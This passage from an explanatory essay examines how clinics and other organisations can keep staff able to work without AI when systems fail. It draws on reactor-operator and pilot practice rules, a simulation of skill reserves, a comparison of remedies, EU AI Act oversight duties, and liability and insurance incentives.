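| Suspecting a stroke in a dizzy patient | Death or disability | Minutes or hours | A hospital, once someone suspects a stroke | Months or more | Keep it in everyone who sees patients |

A clinic's doctors can leave the treatment of a stroke to a hospital, but they have to suspect the stroke themselves, because otherwise the patient won't get there in time. Recognising danger is therefore the last skill a clinic should give up, even if it has excellent specialists on call.

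An institution may also give up a skill that its staff will need elsewhere. Chief Learning Officer's *Deskilling, AI and the questions we should be asking* (2026) points out that many health systems can't afford surgical robots. A surgeon who can operate only with a robot could move to a hospital that doesn't have one.

### Rules that already require practice

Regulators in some industries require workers to keep practising. Under *Conditions of licenses* in the US federal regulations (eCFR), an operator at a nuclear power reactor must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each calendar quarter to keep an active licence. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours of shift duties under supervision before returning to the job, including a full tour of the plant and the required shift handovers, and a plant representative must certify that he has done so.

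Gan and Gan add that every operator takes an annual operating test and practises handling specified abnormal events each year, on a simulator where necessary. These requirements make up for a weakness in the shift rule, which is that an operator may spend most of a quiet shift watching automatic equipment. Bainbridge thought this was poor preparation for taking over. A clinic that copied only the minimum hours, and counted hours spent approving notes, would miss most of the benefit.

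Gan and Gan suggest that other organisations adopt the whole arrangement: a minimum amount of unaided work, a regular unaided test, and a supervised return for anyone who falls below the minimum. They would base the minimum on the performance the organisation needs rather than a number of hours. This makes sense, because nobody knows whether 56 hours a quarter is right for reactor operators, let alone for doctors.

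The reactor rules may change. The NRC (2026), the American nuclear regulator, said in February that it was revising its regulations on operators' licences. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) lists 31 March 2027 as the expected date of the final rule.

Airline pilots in the United States face a simpler requirement: they may not fly passengers unless they have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft in the past 90 days. An airline can easily check this, but landings mainly exercise the hand skills that Casner's 747 pilots had kept and do little for the navigation they struggled with. A clinic would make the same mistake if it required its doctors to take ten blood pressure readings a quarter but didn't require them to diagnose anyone.

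The rule also doesn't specify how much pilots should fly by hand. Gan and Gan report that in 2013, after an increase in manual handling errors, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) urged airlines to include manual flying in routine flights and training. Three years later, the Transportation Department's Inspector General found that the FAA had no process for ensuring that pilots who use and monitor automation stay proficient at manual flying. The FAA was not even well positioned to find out how often they flew manually.

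The audit showed only that the FAA couldn't tell whether pilots had followed the advice. A clinic that encourages its doctors to see "some" patients without AI will have the same problem unless it records how many they see that way and tests what they can do without it.

These rules show what cautious industries consider necessary, but they don't show that the rules work. No regulator has tested the shift minimum by randomly exempting some power stations from it.

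### How much skill to hold in reserve

If a clinic waits until the system fails to retrain its doctors, patients will need decisions before the training has any effect. Gan and Gan calculate how much skill an organisation must already have to get through that period.

Suppose it needs a skill level of 1 throughout an outage, it loses 10% of its skill each period, and new training first helps four periods after the outage begins. If it starts with exactly 1, it has 0.90 after one period, 0.81 after two and 0.729 after three, so it falls short almost at once. To have 1 left after three periods of loss, it must start with

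1 / 0.9³ = 1 / 0.729 ≈ 1.372.

In general, the organisation divides the skill it needs by *q* raised to the power *L* − 1, where *q* is the share of skill that survives each period and *L* is the number of periods before new training helps.

The same arithmetic applies to people. If the clinic needs ten doctors who can pass the cold start, and a tenth of those who can pass leave or get too rusty to pass each month, it needs 14 at the start to have ten three months later. If training takes eight months to help instead of four, it needs 21.

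The 10% loss and the four periods are illustrations. A real clinic may need a smaller reserve, because the calculation assumes that no new skill becomes available before the training takes effect. The clinic may have trainees who will qualify during the outage, or an agreement with another clinic to send help. Its doctors will also be seeing patients unaided, so they may stop losing skill or even regain some. The assumption fits a short period of frantic improvisation better than three months of ordinary clinics without AI.

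#### Why a better tool can leave a weaker reserve

Gan and Gan compare a very good checker with a worse one using two of the three hypothetical organisations in a simulation. Each organisation chooses the amount of practice and training that minimises the combined cost of maintaining skill and missing errors. The figures depend on assumed costs and rates of skill loss, not on measurements from a real organisation.

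| Quality of the checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors found with the checker | Errors found when it first fails | Errors found ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Highest | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

When the checker is very good, extra human skill catches few additional errors, so the organisation stops paying for practice.

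This isn't necessarily a mistake. Over a long run that includes interruptions, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the one with the worst. It does worse only during interruptions, when it misses 41.3% compared with 23.0%. A firm that corrects typing errors should probably accept that. A clinic may care more about its worst day than its average one, particularly if the cause of the interruption also makes the work harder.

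Such a clinic can set a minimum level of skill that applies even during an outage. In the simulation, requiring an organisation to always be able to find at least half the errors adds nothing to its costs with the two weaker checkers, because it would have kept that much skill anyway. With the best checker, the requirement adds about 15%. That percentage depends on the model's assumptions, but setting a minimum need not mean giving up the better tool.

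A supplier's uptime figure is a poor guide to the reserve of doctors a clinic needs. A system that works 99% of the time could be down for about 15 minutes every day or for nearly four days in a row once a year. Patients can wait 15 minutes, but a four-day outage requires doctors who can work without the system.

### Comparing the remedies

In a Boston Consulting Group survey that Singh and colleagues cite, about half of business leaders said they already saw deskilling. Diaz reports in *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (2026) that hospitals are introducing safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgement.

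The table compares six possible responses. Nobody has tested them against each other, so the comparison relies on indirect evidence and some judgement.

| Remedy | Evidence that it would help | Main cost | Where it helps most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled work without AI | Moderate: recent practice predicts pilots' manual skill | Slower work, and possibly worse care | Outages |
| Simulation | Good for specific skills, uncertain for unfamiliar cases | Staff time | Rare and dangerous cases |
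| A small group who always work unaided | Strong in principle, since they never stop practising | Lost output every day | Uncovered cases |
| A second independent tool | Depends on whether it really is independent | Buying and validating it | Outages and some silent errors |
| Delaying or stopping the service | Strong where waiting is safe | Backlogs and referrals | Outages |
| AI that asks for the user's framing first | Mixed for catching errors, almost none for preserving skill | A few minutes per case | Silent errors |

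#### Practising on real and simulated patients

Singh and colleagues mention that institutions already use arrangements such as settings without AI, staged access, and a minimum number of cases that a person must handle alone before getting access. The minimum mainly protects beginners, who might otherwise never acquire the skill. *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine* (Dyrda, 2026) reports that managers at Banner Health, an American hospital system, scrutinise every AI tool before it reaches trainees.

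The simplest way for an experienced doctor to practice unaided is to work one day a week without AI. She would practice the whole job, including choosing the order of her questions. But this may harm patients. Judging by the Norwegian colonoscopy trial, in about eight of every hundred patients, an inexperienced doctor working without AI would miss a polyp that she would have found with it. The same trial suggests that experienced doctors' patients would not be measurably worse off.

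The clinic could avoid much of this drawback by having the doctor interview the patient and write her own diagnosis and plan, then having the AI system check them before the patient leaves. She practises the whole task, the patient still benefits from the system, and she finds out within minutes what she may have missed. This takes longer than reviewing a draft, and she may still give up a correct diagnosis when the system disagrees. Still, this is probably the best use of AI for a clinic that wants its doctors to keep the skill to work unaided.

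Simulation carries no risk to patients, and it lets doctors practise on cases they might otherwise see once in ten years. Gan and Gan cite a 2011 meta-analysis in which simulation combined with deliberate practice produced better results than traditional clinical training for specific skills. They caution that organisers have to check, for each task, whether the exercises cover the range of cases found in routine work. The airline pilots had practised with puzzling instrument readings, but that practice helped them little when they met a new failure. A clinic should therefore vary its exercises rather than repeat the same case every year.

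Courses about AI are easier to organise, but they teach something different. Becker's Hospital Review's *Ohio health system spreads AI literacy to physicians* describes a programme at Premier Health that helps doctors understand what an algorithm can do and when it might fail. That may help them know when to doubt an AI draft, but it doesn't give them practice at diagnosing a patient without one.

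#### Keeping a few people who always work unaided

If two of the clinic's 20 doctors never use the system, their skill won't fade for lack of practice. They can take the patients the system doesn't cover and supervise colleagues who are returning to unaided work. But the two will work more slowly every day, and they can't replace everyone else during an outage. If each doctor normally sees 20 patients a day, and an unaided doctor can see 15, the two of them can see 30 of the clinic's 400 daily patients.

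The clinic also has to count the people who can do the specific job it needs done. Gan and Gan give an example from ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Between 2024 and 2025, submissions rose by about 60% and the number of reviewers more than doubled. But the number of area chairs, who weigh the reviews and help decide which papers to accept, rose by only 32%, so each had about 14 submissions instead of 12. Similarly, a clinic could have plenty of doctors who can treat dizziness but too few who can decide which of 400 patients must be seen today.

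A small group will also shrink as its members retire. To replace them, the clinic needs to train some beginners without the system, and those beginners may prefer jobs where they can use it.

#### Buying another tool, or waiting

If a second system can do the work, the clinic may need little or no human reserve for an outage. But two products with different names may run on the same underlying model or cloud service, so one fault could stop both. They may also make the same errors. A second system is no help with the baby unless its makers validated it for infants. And by making outages less common, it gives the clinic even less reason to keep its doctors in practice.

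Delaying the work does little harm if it can safely wait, as depreciation could at the Finnish firm. The clinic can also partly stop by referring more patients than usual. In Gan and Gan's simulation, the organisation with the best checker finds 21.5% of errors at the start of an interruption if it accepts false alarms on 5% of sound work, and 50.6% if it accepts them on 20%. In a clinic, many of those false alarms would be healthy people sent to hospital, so referring more patients works only if the hospital has room for them and isn't using the same system.

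#### Asking for the doctor's framing first

Shell requires early-career employees to frame a problem before they use AI, according to a Boston Consulting Group report that Singh and colleagues cite. A clinic could build this into its software. Before seeing the system's draft, the doctor would summarise the problem, list the causes she would consider and say what she would ask next.

This is more demanding than the commit-first designs that ask only for an answer, and it gives her practice at recalling and generating, which ordinary review does not. It may also help her notice what the draft leaves out. It gives her less practice at interviewing, because she doesn't have to decide what to ask next after hearing a patient's answer. The bigger problem is the lack of evidence that people who work this way for years keep their unaided skill.

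Framing also takes time. At two minutes a case, a doctor who reviews 40 notes a day would spend 80 minutes on it. If the system prompted her to frame only a random eight of the 40, it would take 16 minutes, and she would have less reason to rush.

No single remedy seems sufficient for the clinic whose reviewers failed the cold start. The clinic could use framing questions and simulations to help every doctor recognise dangerous cases, keep a few doctors who always work unaided, and postpone non-urgent work during an outage. It should repeat the cold start after six months to see whether its doctors have improved.

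### What European law requires of overseers

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override its output or stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

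These duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. A European clinic's diagnostic system would probably come under the later date.

As Gan and Gan point out, the Act does not specify how overseers should stay competent once AI does the routine work, or how anyone should verify that they can do the work when the system is unavailable. This gap matters because overseers can stop the system themselves. A doctor who stops it because she suspects an unflagged error has to continue without it, but the Act doesn't explicitly require her to be able to finish the case.

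A regulator could reasonably argue that "necessary competence" is a continuing requirement, so an organisation breaks the rule if it leaves oversight to people who have lost that competence. But the Act sets no minimum amount of practice, requires no unaided test and provides no procedure for people whose skills have declined. A hospital could appoint excellent doctors in 2028, keep their certificates on file, and not know in 2032 whether they could still do the work.

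### Why firms keep too little skill

Even a firm that understands the risk may not pay for enough practice, because other people suffer most of the harm. Suppose practised staff would prevent five more serious errors a year than unpractised staff, each error does €100,000 of harm, and the practice costs €300,000 a year. The practice is worthwhile overall, since it prevents €500,000 of harm. But if the firm pays for only 30% of the harm, practice saves it only €150,000, so it is financially better off letting its staff lose the skill.

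Gan and Gan get a similar result in their simulation. With the middle-quality checker, an organisation that bears all the harm finds 50% of errors when the checker first fails. One that bears 30% of the harm keeps less than a quarter as much skill and finds 23%.

Staff can also take their skill to another employer or use it to demand a higher wage. Singh and colleagues cite the economist Gary Becker's argument that, for this reason, firms in a competitive market won't pay for general training. In their own model, the same problem reduces the practice a firm gives people to keep them skilled, unless workers care strongly about which employer will develop their skills. In that case, a firm may concentrate practice on its most skilled people, who value it most, although its least skilled people have the most to learn before they could step in for the AI.

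#### Liability

The simplest correction is to make the firm pay for all the harm. The practice in the example would then save the firm €500,000 and cost it €300,000, so the firm would buy it. This works only if someone can trace the harm to the firm. The man whose angina the clinic mistook for reflux may never learn that the draft was wrong, and if he sues, the clinic can show that a qualified doctor approved the note.

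A firm could also promise in its contracts to pay for errors. Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy and so has a stake in the subject, argues that such a promise is evidence of the staff's skill, which a good report no longer is, because an AI system can write an excellent one for anyone. A firm whose staff can catch the system's mistakes expects to pay damages less often, so the promise costs it less.

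The law limits how much a firm can promise to pay. If clients can prove only half of the failures, the firm has to promise twice the loss for them to recover the full amount on average. English and American courts may refuse to enforce a sum that is out of proportion to the client's legitimate interest, treating it as a penalty. Bauer suggests that firms in this position should make errors easier to prove, for example by keeping better logs. His comparison of countries and professions uses assumed values, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't measure how often it occurs.

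#### Insurance

Insurance could weaken the incentive again, because an insured firm no longer pays the whole cost of its errors. If the insurer charges every radiology practice the same premium, the practices that keep their skills subsidise those that don't.

Unlike a client, an insurer can look inside a firm before setting a premium. *Insuring the Fallback* (Bauer, 2026) models insurers that inspect training logs, drills and staffing rosters. If the insurer charges practised firms less, they gain from keeping their skill even though the insurer pays for many of their errors. If the insurer doesn't inspect, a higher policy limit doesn't widen the range of jobs for which a firm's promise can show clients that its staff are skilled. This is only a model, but it suggests that governments shouldn't expect more AI insurance alone to preserve skills.

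Bauer reports that insurers began to offer separate cover for AI liability in 2025 and 2026, while some general policies started to exclude generative AI in January 2026. A firm that loses its cover will bear more of the cost of its mistakes, and may take practice more seriously if it has enough money to pay for them.

Inspecting practice logs has the same weakness as counting a pilot's landings, since a firm can record a lot of practice without its staff improving. An insurer would learn more from an unaided test, but if a firm's premium depended on the results, the firm would have a strong reason to rehearse its staff for the test.
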